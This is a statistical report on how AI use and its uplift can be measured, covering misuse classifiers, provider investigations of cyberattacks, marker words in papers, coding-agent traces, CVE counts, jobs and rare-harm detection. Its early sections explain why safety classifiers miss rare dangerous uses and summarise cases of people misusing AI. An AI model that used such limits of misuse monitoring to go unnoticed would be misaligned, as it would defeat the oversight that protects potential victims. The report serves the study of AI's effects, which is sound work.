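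Managers made up 23% of the survey's respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing, so inferring users' jobs from the labels on their conversations would miss many managers.

### When the signal is rare

An eightfold rise in a common topic stands out even if the classifier makes some mistakes. Dangerous uses are presumably far rarer, so the classifier's false alarms can hide even a large change in them.

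If 10 out of a million conversations are truly concerning, even a classifier that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 1 in every 1,000 harmless conversations will produce about 1,000 false flags. Only about 1% of its flags will be correct.

If the number of truly concerning conversations doubles to 20, the expected number of flags rises from 1,010 to 1,020. But the number of flags also varies by chance, and the difference between two months has a standard deviation of about √(1,010 + 1,020), or 45. A rise of 10 is too small to distinguish from that variation. Even if nothing had changed, the second month would have at least 10 more flags than the first about four times in ten.

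| | 1 million conversations | 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Truly concerning, before and after doubling | 10 and 20 | 1,000 and 2,000 |
| False flags each month | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| Expected rise in flags | 10 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | about 45 | about 450 |
| Share of flags that are correct before doubling | about 1% | about 1% |

A sample 100 times larger makes the rise easier to detect because the real increase grows 100-fold while the chance variation grows only tenfold. In the larger sample, the rise is about 2.2 standard deviations, which would be statistically significant by the usual test about 60% of the time. Reaching the conventional 80% would take about 160 million conversations a month. Signals uses one million, and it doesn't publish figures based on 100 or fewer messages, so a category of 10 or 20 would be hidden anyway.

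A larger sample doesn't make the classifier more accurate. About 99 of every 100 flags are still false, so nobody can tell from a flag alone whether a conversation is dangerous. The comparison also assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same. If it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 1,000, the larger sample gains 1,000 false flags, as many as the real doubling added. A popular film about a pandemic or an update to the classifier could easily cause a change of that size.

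A second check on the flagged conversations would help more. If it removed 99% of the false flags and kept all the real ones, the number of flags in the larger sample would rise from about 2,000 to 3,000, with chance variation of only about 70. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and both might wrongly flag a novelist's realistic question about poison.

Better checking doesn't remove the need for a large sample. With the original million conversations, a gap as large as the one between 10 and 20 would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if the classifier were perfect.

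All of these calculations treat conversations as independent, which they often aren't. One person running an automated agent could produce hundreds of similar conversations in a week, so a statistically convincing doubling might come from a single user, with no change in how many people are capable of harm. The count would also include every attempt to get help, including those by people who received nothing useful or could have managed without AI.

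### What investigations add

Unlike usage statistics, investigations follow a small number of people in detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biological misuse.

In one case, Anthropic linked an operation to Russian espionage and identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Investigators could connect the use of AI to particular victims, which counts of topics cannot do. Providers also look for patterns across accounts, and Anthropic concluded that the suspected ShinyHunters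 affiliates, who seemed to be working separately, were part of the same overall operation.

Cases like these can also expose errors in the usage statistics. The ShinyHunters operators stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That activity would initially have looked like the victim's own in the provider's records.

In these cases, Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, which it defines as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Its investigators judge that individual operators ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The investigators know these operations well, and their judgment is plausible, but they have no comparison group. Anthropic notes that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks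 before AI, so some of the thefts might have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly or against fewer victims.

The cases also can't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and states that they aren't typical. If next year's report contains twice as many cases, the reason could be more attacks, more investigators or better detection. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, fewer attackers may have tried those models, or Anthropic may have missed some who did.

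Account suspensions are easier to count, but the totals are still hard to interpret. Rijo mentions that the researcher behind a viral privacy claim about a Samsung television had a suspended OpenAI account. Whatever the reason for that suspension, a total would count it the same as the suspension of an account used to defraud thousands of people. The total would also rise if OpenAI tightened its rules, or if one person kept opening new accounts and having them suspended.

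Dividing suspensions by total use would not give a reliable rate of misuse. If Signals still excludes banned accounts, the sample used as the denominator is missing the conversations that led to the suspensions. To produce a usable rate, a provider would have to draw a random sample of conversations before removing any accounts, check it for misuse and publish how often its checks were wrong.

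## Can AI use be measured from what people publish?

Each provider's records leave out people who use another company's assistant or run an open-weight model privately. Published work can partly fill that gap, because AI tends to leave traces in a text whichever model the writer used. These traces are useful only across many texts. A sudden spread of the word "delves" through thousands of papers probably means their authors are writing differently, but the word doesn't prove that AI helped with any particular paper.

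*Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses such shifts to estimate how many papers AI has helped to write. It analyses 1,194,287 English-language papers published between 2017 and 2025, all from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research.

### How the marker-word method works

The method starts with 379 marker words that became unusually common in abstracts in 2024. They are style words, such as "these" and "potential", that can appear in a paper on any subject. For each word, Holzwarth and colleagues calculated the monthly share of papers that used it at least once. They fitted a straight line to the shares from 2018 through 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, and extended it to 2025 as their counterfactual.

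For "these", the line predicts that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word. The actual share was 50%. If the line is right, AI put the word into at least 17% of abstracts. But AI must also have edited some abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, and the gap of 17 points leaves those out. A mixture equation allows for them:

q = (1 − a) × p + a × r

Here q is the observed share of papers with the word (0.50), p is the expected share without AI (0.33), a is the share of papers that AI helped to write, and r is the share of those AI-assisted papers that contain the word. Solving for a gives:

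a = (q − p) ÷ (r − p)

Nobody can observe r directly, but it can't be more than 1. Setting r to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible, so a must be at least (q − p) ÷ (1 − p). For "these", that minimum is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or about 25% of abstracts. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word, and 17 of those now have it.

This lower bound can be far below the true share. If only 60% of AI-assisted abstracts contained "these", the same figures would imply that AI helped with 63% of all abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers that contained at least one word from a whole group of markers. With a large enough group, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, so r is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. If the group is too large, however, nearly every paper written without AI also contains one, so AI use can barely raise the count. Too small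 a group also gives a weak bound, as with the 200 rarest markers, which gave only 11% for abstracts in December 2025.

They tried groups of different sizes, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and used the highest remaining bound as their estimate. Picking the highest of several noisy numbers could exaggerate the result, so they tested the procedure on simulated data with 100,000 documents and 500 marker words. The method recovered the share of AI-assisted documents to within 2 points, whatever share they put in. This was a good test of the arithmetic and the choice of words, but the simulation supplied the correct word frequencies for human writing, so it didn't test the straight line used to estimate them.

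### What the method found

By this estimate, AI helped to write 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. In December 2025 the figure was 89%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A paper counts towards the 89% if any part of it shows detectable AI use, so a paper with one AI-polished paragraph counts the same as one that AI drafted entirely.

AI has more chances to leave a marker in a longer section, so sections of different lengths are hard to compare. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on random 255-word passages.

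| Part of the paper | Whole section, December 2025 | 255-word passage, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

Passages from the Discussion were about twice as likely to show signs of AI as passages from the Methods. The last row is a better guide than the 89% to how much of the text AI touched, and it also gives a rough idea of the method's precision. Weighting the four sections by their typical length suggests that about 49% of passages should show signs of AI, but the direct estimate is 40%. The figures needn't agree, because each is a lower bound based on a different group of marker words, but a gap of 9 points is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

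Earlier studies that used the simple gap, q − p, put AI use in 2024 at between 12% and 16%, much lower than the new method's estimates of 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers. Other researchers have tried to measure r by asking a model to write sample texts. Two such studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 got 18% and 35%, so the answer depends heavily on the model and the prompt. The new estimates are closer to researchers' own reports. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing.

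### Can the old trend still be trusted?

Small errors in the straight line used to project marker use without AI can change the estimate a great deal. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared countries, they used one fixed group of markers. About 95% of papers in 2025 contained at least one of them, and the resulting estimate of 68% AI use implies that about 84% would have done so without AI. The estimate therefore depends on the fall in marker-free papers from about 16% to 5%. If the true share without AI were 88% instead of 84%, estimated AI use would drop to 58%. If it were 80%, the estimate would rise to 75%. The main results for full papers are more sensitive to such errors because they use a larger group of words, which leaves fewer marker-free papers.

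Changes in how people write could make the method overcount or undercount AI use. People who read a lot of AI text may start to copy its style, and there is some evidence that this has happened in speech. The method would then count human writing as AI-assisted. Other people deliberately avoid words known as signs of AI, and some presumably delete them from text that AI wrote, so the method would miss real use. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they believe both are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing.

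The assumption that word use would have followed its earlier trend without AI is plausible for 2023 and 2024, when marker words spread much faster than writing habits usually change, but it becomes less convincing every year. An estimate for December 2025 extends a five-year trend by three years, and an estimate for 2030 would extend it by eight. Researchers have no newer body of writing that they know is free of AI to correct the trend. They could check part of the assumption by fitting a line to 2013–2017 and predicting 2018–2022, when almost no writing was AI-assisted. Any AI use the method detected in those years would be error. This test would show how far ordinary language drifts from a straight line, but not how much people have since copied AI or reacted against it.

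### Traces in computer code

AI use leaves more explicit traces in software. Some AI tools add a line naming themselves as co-author when a programmer saves a change to a project (a commit). Researchers can count these lines without estimating what programmers would have written without AI, but they only see the AI use that programmers leave visible.

Counts of AI use in published code for 2026 differ enormously. The software industry analyst firm RedMonk looked at commits in 15 large infrastructure projects. In *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), the software engineer Andrew Nesbitt extended the count to 5,682 repositories that other software depends on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured pull requests in about 1,000 repositories. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Robbes, Matricon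 and colleagues searched recently created projects for any trace of a coding agent. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own count, which covers pull requests across the platform.

| What was counted | Period in 2026 | Share with visible AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in 15 infrastructure projects | January to June | under 1% |
| Commits in 5,682 critical repositories | January to June | 4.1% |
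| Pull requests in 1,152 repositories | April to June | 16.8% |
| Pull requests across GitHub | September | over 40% |
| New projects with any trace of an agent | early April | 72% to 76% |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. In the last row, one AI-assisted commit is enough for a whole project to count. The choice of projects matters too. *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Nesbitt repeated RedMonk's count on the same 15 projects and got 0.54%. Searching for more kinds of mark raised this to 1.05%, whereas searching for RedMonk's original two kinds in the larger set of repositories gave 3.57%. Even in that larger set, ten projects supplied 40.8% of all the marks. Robbes and colleagues found traces in only 26% to 33% of older projects. They warn that their sample may favour agents, because a new project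 needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, which is easier to reach quickly with AI.

The counts show that visible use is growing fast. In Nesbitt's repositories, the share of commits with a declared AI mark rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Across GitHub, the share of pull requests that an agent started rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. Some of the growth could come from better labelling. Antipov reports that most of the increase in Nesbitt's data came from notes crediting AI with assistance, and that 57% of the mentions were of Claude Code. Developers who switched to Claude Code from a tool that leaves no mark would raise the count without using AI more.

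Developers can easily switch the marks off, and there are signs that a lot of AI use is hidden. Robbes and colleagues found that commits with no sign of AI added a median of 29 lines in new projects and 10 in older ones. They think it implausible that people alone became so much more productive, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. GitHub's figures raise a similar suspicion. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. Together with the percentages, this implies that pull requests not credited to agents also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. GitHub may have gained many new users in those six months, but it would be surprising if agents had no part in that growth.

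### From use to uplift

Like usage records, counts of these traces don't measure uplift. An author who asked AI to fix a few commas counts towards the 89% just as much as one who couldn't have written the paper in English without it. Grant applications are one of the few kinds of writing where researchers can link AI use to a clear result.

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied applications to the two main US funders of academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two large universities gave them about 5,700 confidential proposals from 2021 to 2025, including unsuccessful ones. They also used the public summaries of about 131,000 funded grants and the papers those grants produced.

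The researchers estimated the share of each summary's sentences that AI had modified by comparing the summary's vocabulary with that of summaries from 2021 and of GPT-3.5 rewrites of those 2021 summaries. This approach depends on which model does the rewriting, so they repeated the analysis with models from three other companies and got broadly similar results.

Qian and colleagues then related AI use to success in three stages. The first adjusted only for the amount of money involved. The second also adjusted for the year and the scientific field. The third compared each investigator's grants with the same investigator's other grants, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as talent or reputation.

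| Outcome | Adjusted for funding amount | Also for year and field | Compared with the same investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH: winning a grant | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19* |
| NSF: winning a grant | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| NIH: papers published | −0.24* | −0.04 | 0.27* |
| NSF: papers published | −0.10* | 0.14* | −0.02 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant results. The figures compare a proposal with no AI-modified sentences to one with only AI-modified sentences, which is far larger than the usual difference between proposals. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use is associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of winning an NIH grant, and with about 5% more papers from NIH grants. AI use was not significantly associated with highly cited papers at either agency.

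The estimate for NIH papers changes from clearly negative to clearly positive as adjustments are added. The negative estimate probably arises because recent grants contain more AI writing and have had less time to produce papers. It almost disappears after the adjustment for year and field, and the positive estimate appears only when investigators are compared with themselves. At NSF, that same comparison removes an apparent benefit. A study that compared AI users with non-users could therefore have reported a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on the agency and the adjustments.

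Comparing people with themselves is the best of the three approaches, but it works only for investigators with more than one grant, who are about 21% of those in the public NIH data. It also can't account for how someone chooses when to use AI. An investigator might write an ambitious proposal by hand and let AI draft a safe one that is likely to win funding and lead quickly to papers. Proposals with more AI writing were closer in content to what the agency had recently funded, which gives this possibility some support. Qian and colleagues therefore describe their results as correlations, not as effects of AI.

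Even if AI caused the NIH results, the better odds of funding couldn't be added up, because applicants compete for a limited budget. The additional papers may add to what science produces or may only divide the same findings among more papers, and a count of publications doesn't show which.

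## When can a change in the world be credited to AI?

Qian and colleagues could estimate how much AI was used in each grant application, but most public statistics aren't linked to AI use. Police figures don't show which fraudsters used a chatbot, nor do business registers show which founders had AI help with their business plans. To credit AI with a change in such a statistic, researchers have to estimate what the statistic would have been without AI, using either its earlier values or data from people and places that AI has affected less.

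### Three ways to estimate what would have happened

The simplest method is to look for a break in a time series. Holzwarth and colleagues did this by extending the old trend in marker words and crediting the gap above it to AI. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, that nothing else important changed at about the same time, and that people kept collecting the statistic the same way. It works best when the cause has a clear starting date, but AI has spread and improved gradually. Researchers can therefore choose among many dates, and if they try enough of them, they may find a break by chance.

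The second method is difference-in-differences, which the study of Italy's ChatGPT ban used. It subtracts the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed one, which removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which researchers can partly check by looking at earlier years. With AI, the less exposed group is usually exposed to some extent too. If AI raises output by 10% in one group of occupations and by 4% in another, the method gives 6 percentage points. It leaves out the gain that both groups share, which is a serious drawback for measuring a total.

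When no single group makes a good comparison, researchers can build a synthetic one. Suppose one country adopts AI much earlier than others. It used to register 10 new businesses a year per 1,000 people, while country A registered 8 and country B registered 13. A mix of 60% A and 40% B also gives 10. If the mix later rises to 11 and the early adopter rises to 12, the estimated effect is one extra business per 1,000 people. In real studies, researchers match many years of data, then repeat the calculation as if each comparison country had been the early adopter, to see how often chance produces an equally large gap. The method assumes that the mix would have kept tracking the early adopter without AI, and that AI has not affected the countries in the mix. General-purpose assistants reached much of the world at about the same time, so unaffected countries are hard to find.

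### More than 100,000 software flaws

Software vulnerabilities are a good test of these methods because the counts are public and the change is very large. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. Organisations around the world give publicly disclosed flaws an ID number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the 2025 total of 48,150 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The company believes researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

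Whether this is a break depends on the forecast. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted 59,427 new vulnerabilities for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The November count was still within that interval. Google counted 10,740 in August, and at that rate the year would end at about 117,000, just below the upper limit. The autumn was busier than August, so the final total will probably be higher. That would be surprising, but FIRST's interval included totals nearly as large.

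The first alternative explanation is reporting effort. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, examined the 20,293 CVEs published from January to April, 6,420 more than a FIRST forecast had implied. GitHub published 4,313 of them, up from 785 a year earlier, largely because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed in its own system. VulnCheck, which also assigns CVE numbers, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin concludes that these two organisations almost entirely explain the excess over the forecast. Their combined growth of about 4,300 is closer to two-thirds of the excess, which is still a large share to come mostly from a change in record-keeping.

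Similar evidence comes from a rival catalogue kept by the security company Flashpoint, which collects disclosures from their original sources. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 21,667 vulnerability disclosures in the first half of 2026, only 8% more than in the previous period, while VulnCheck found that CVEs grew by 45% over the previous six months. The two companies count different things, so the comparison is rough, but real discoveries probably grew more slowly than CVE numbers did in that half-year.

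Record-keeping is a much weaker explanation for what happened next. Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026) notes that Microsoft's monthly security release covered about 100 vulnerabilities on average before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Dontje traces most of the new flaws to old code in widely used products, and expects the numbers to fall again once developers clear the backlog. But Microsoft's extra 1,300 or so in October is a small part of the total, which was already above 10,000 a month. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including organisations clearing backlogs and open-source projects that are only now getting sustained scrutiny.

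Comparing Mozilla, the Linux kernel and Google's Chrome browser doesn't isolate AI's effect on the number of vulnerabilities found, because the three projects weren't on parallel trends and people were probably using AI to search all of them. Mozilla worked with Anthropic to search the code of its Firefox browser with AI, and Mozilla's CVEs (publicly catalogued vulnerabilities) rose by 141% between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The Linux kernel's CVEs rose by 27%, so a difference-in-differences estimate based on Linux attributes 114 percentage points of Mozilla's increase to AI. But Chrome is at least as natural a comparison, and its CVEs rose by 385%. An estimate based on Chrome would suggest that AI-assisted searching made Mozilla's increase smaller.

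Duplicate entries are too few to explain the doubling. CVE.ICU, another public tally, had 97,664 entries on the morning after VulnCheck's count, a difference of less than 3%. If 5% of VulnCheck's entries were duplicates, about 95,000 would remain, still nearly twice the 2025 figure. Some flaws also go uncounted. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 293 of the flaws fixed in two versions of Firefox, but Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the four months, so many of the flaws can't have received their own CVE number.

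The share of discoveries that depended on AI is harder to establish. VulnCheck's view that AI drives most of them is an informed judgment, not a count. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identifies only 1,061 flaws whose finders credited AI, which would be about 3% of the half-year's total. Finders don't have to mention AI, so the real share is certainly higher, and it has probably grown since June. Someone might also have found some of these flaws without AI a few months later. The timing, the age of the code and Microsoft's explanation make a good case that AI caused much of the later surge, but nobody has measured how much.

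### Are attackers exploiting twice as many?

Most of these flaws will never harm anyone. VulnCheck finds that attackers have exploited about 1.4% of them, and that this share is stable. If the share stays constant while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. At 1.4%, there would be 674 exploited flaws in the 2025 total and about 1,400 in the November 2026 total.

The real rise is smaller because the share wasn't constant. VulnCheck (2026) identified 884 flaws that attackers began exploiting in 2025, or 1.8% of that year's CVEs. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the share at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The share has therefore been stable only since early 2026. VulnCheck's count for 2026 had reached 1,363 by mid-November, 54% more than in all of 2025.

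Other organisations keep their own lists. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, reports how much the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has grown.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Growth in monthly pace since 2025 |
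|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 12% |
| VulnCheck | January to 13 November | 1,363 | 78% |
| Google | January to August | 141 | 67% |
| CISA | January to September | – | 37% |

In *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott (2026) gives Google's growth figure as almost 100%, perhaps because Google compared the same months of both years. All the lists show more exploitation in 2026, but depending on the list, it rose by a third or doubled.

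VulnCheck's two rows also show an unexplained jump in the growth of its count, from about 80 a month until June to more than 190 a month after that. Attackers may have become much more active over the summer. VulnCheck may also have added sources, or the November figure may include entries that the half-year report would have left out. Until someone explains the jump, the 78% deserves less trust than the 12%.

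Growth since 2025 was not necessarily caused by AI. CISA's list had already grown by 30% from 2024 to 2025, and another 30% increase would have put the 2026 figure only about 5% below its actual level. This use of the time-series method is crude because it bases the trend on a single earlier year, but it leaves little growth to credit to AI. Detection effort also affects the figures. Garrity links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for a popular website system.

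A delay between a flaw's publication and its exploitation can hide a real increase in dangerous flaws. Suppose organisations publish 1,000 flaws a month and attackers exploit 2% of them, always six months after publication. If the monthly total jumps to 2,000, attackers will still exploit only 20 a month for the next six months, so the number exploited each month will fall from 2% to 1% of the number published that month. Attackers will then begin exploiting 40 a month, and the share will return to 2%. We should therefore expect the share to fall during a surge even if the new flaws are just as dangerous as the old ones.

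In the real data, the lag between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is long. According to Garrity, the median flaw exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers may have become faster, and Google's researchers suspect that some use AI to study published fixes. But some of the drop could come from the surge in new flaws, because when many more flaws are new, the exploited ones will tend to be newer too.

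A fairer test gives each group of flaws the same amount of time to be exploited. Garrity counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. This is the best evidence that the early growth in disclosures did not bring a matching growth in attacks. But the count covers only the months before most of the surge, so the most useful next step would be to repeat it for flaws published since July.

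Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%. This comparison tests whether flaws that AI finds are unusually dangerous, but not how much AI helps attackers, who can use it just as well on flaws that people found.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

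When AI finds a software flaw, society's defences improve only if someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's models to search important software for flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's criticism that seven months of work had led to only 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 1,654 were duplicates. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

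The fix rate of 0.6% (217 out of 37,966) understates how often developers fix the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidate flaws found by then, and developers can't fix flaws that nobody has confirmed and passed on to them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partner companies find and quietly fix in their own products. One version of Firefox alone fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's models had found, more than the 217 fixes in the whole ledger.

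The backlog is still real. When Anthropic began offering open-source projects free AI scans, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities. In October, curl began taking reports of less serious flaws in public so that more people could help assess and fix them. In Cunningham's formula, finding and fixing have an elasticity near zero, because finding flaws much faster helps defenders little if repairs take as long as before. A count of discoveries will then overstate how much safer AI has made software. Changes like curl's will also make later counts harder to compare with earlier ones.

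### Three studies of young workers

Studies of youth employment mostly compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Three of these studies seem to disagree. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

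The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, 100 of them young, employers might normally hire 100 people a year to replace those who leave. If they hire 20 fewer, and all 20 would have been young, hiring and youth employment both fall by 20%, but headcount falls by only 2%. A study of headcount could easily miss a 2% fall, so the American and French results may describe much the same change.

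The Canadian result is a stronger challenge because youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring fell by 15% in exposed jobs and 12% in the others, AI's estimated effect would be a 15% drop in a before-and-after comparison but only 3 percentage points using difference-in-differences. Something that hurt young people across all jobs, such as a weak economy, would explain most of the fall. Canada could also differ from the United States in how quickly employers have adopted AI or in which industries hire young people, so the studies could have different results and both be right.

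Interference can also create a gap between occupations without any jobs being lost, even if the gap is measured well. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten of them move from the first group to the second. The exposed occupations now employ 90, about 18% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed ones, although everyone still has a job. Even a count of lost jobs wouldn't show how much capability AI had added. An employer might hire fewer graduates because AI does their work well, or because a manager expects that it soon will.

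Fraud would be a natural next case, since authorities recorded scam losses long before generative AI. But reported losses can rise because there are more scams, because each victim loses more, or because more victims come forward, and victims often can't tell whether AI wrote the message that fooled them. A better test would be whether scams that depend on fluent writing or imitated voices grew more after generative AI arrived than scams that don't. That requires official figures that separate the two kinds in the same way every year.

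### What national output statistics miss

Brookings' *Counting AI* gives several reasons why AI might add to capability across a whole economy without showing up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale.

Accounting can obscure AI's effect on productivity. If a company's staff spend a year preparing data for AI and reorganising their work around it, statisticians usually record that work as an ordinary cost, although they would record the purchase of a machine as an investment. Productivity then looks worse while the company is building up its ability to use AI, and better once the work pays off. Economists call this the J-curve. A study that stops early may find that AI has made a company less productive.

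Price indices can also obscure AI's contribution. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the money people spend by a price index. Suppose an accounting program still costs $100 after its maker adds an AI assistant that makes it twice as useful. If the index counts this as the same product at the same price, measured real output doesn't change. If it adjusts fully for quality, the measured price halves and real output doubles. Brookings considers the indices for software too coarse and slow to catch many such improvements.

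GDP also leaves out most of what people gain from free services. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a medical letter or plan a garden may save hours, but no money changes hands. If she would otherwise have paid a professional, GDP could fall. GDP probably misses much diffuse uplift for this reason, since about two-thirds of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work. It omits some costs too, including lost privacy and greater exposure to cyberattacks, so correcting it only for the missing benefits would overstate AI's net benefit.

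Even if growth were measured perfectly, a modest effect from AI would take years to detect. Anthropic's estimates of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points in the cases nearest its main assumptions. Suppose annual growth normally varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Detecting a 1.8-point increase with 80% power would then take about three and a half years of data, while detecting a 0.6-point increase would take about 31 years, during which many other things would change.

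Brookings proposes a quicker measure, an index of AI use by industry and region that would combine surveys with providers' token counts. Existing surveys produce different figures depending on the questions. In December 2025, about 18% of American firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, while nearly 26% of workers in a Gallup panel that quarter used it daily or several times a week. An index could show sooner where use is growing, and so which industries to compare. But token counts are a poor measure of value, as Anthropic's comparison of pharmacists and statistical assistants showed.

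## Would a rise in rare, severe harm be noticed in time?

Even with growth figures published every year, statisticians could need 31 years to confirm a modest effect of AI on growth. A mass poisoning or a deliberately caused epidemic may happen only once a decade or less, so there are very few events from which to detect a rise.

### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose one kind of attack happens once a decade on average, at random times, and one attack doesn't make another more or less likely. Some decades will have no attacks and others will have two or three. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each outcome. If the average number of events in a period is m, the probability of exactly k events is:

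P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). With an average of one attack per decade (m = 1), the chance of a decade with no attacks is e^(−1), or 37%. If AI doubles the rate, m becomes 2 and the chance falls to e^(−2), or 14%.

| Attacks in ten years | Probability at the old rate | Probability at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
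| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 18% | 27% |
| Three | 6% | 18% |
| Four or more | 2% | 14% |

If attacks have averaged one a decade, about 8% of decades will have three or more by chance. Three attacks in a decade would alarm most people, but a researcher who accepts at most a 5% risk of a false alarm has to wait for a fourth. Even if the rate has doubled, the chance of four or more attacks in a decade is only about 14%.

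Over 90 years, the old rate would produce nine attacks on average, with about a 4% chance of 15 or more. The doubled rate would produce 18 on average, with about a 79% chance of 15 or more. A one-sided test at the 5% level would therefore need about 90 years of data to detect the doubling with roughly 80% power, and by then AI would have added nine attacks on average.

Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm takes as long as the old rate would have taken to produce about nine events. For a 10% rise, the figure is about 650 events, and for a tenfold rise it is 0.3.

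| Old rate | 10% rise | Doubling | Tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a decade | 6,500 years | 90 years | 3 years |
| Once a year | 650 years | 9 years | 4 months |
| 100 a year | 6.5 years | 5 weeks | 1 day |

Statistics would therefore show a dramatic rise in attacks fairly quickly, since two attacks within three years would be enough. But diffuse uplift could easily cause a smaller rise. In the earlier hypothetical population, a skill gain too small for most people to notice roughly doubled the number above a high threshold.

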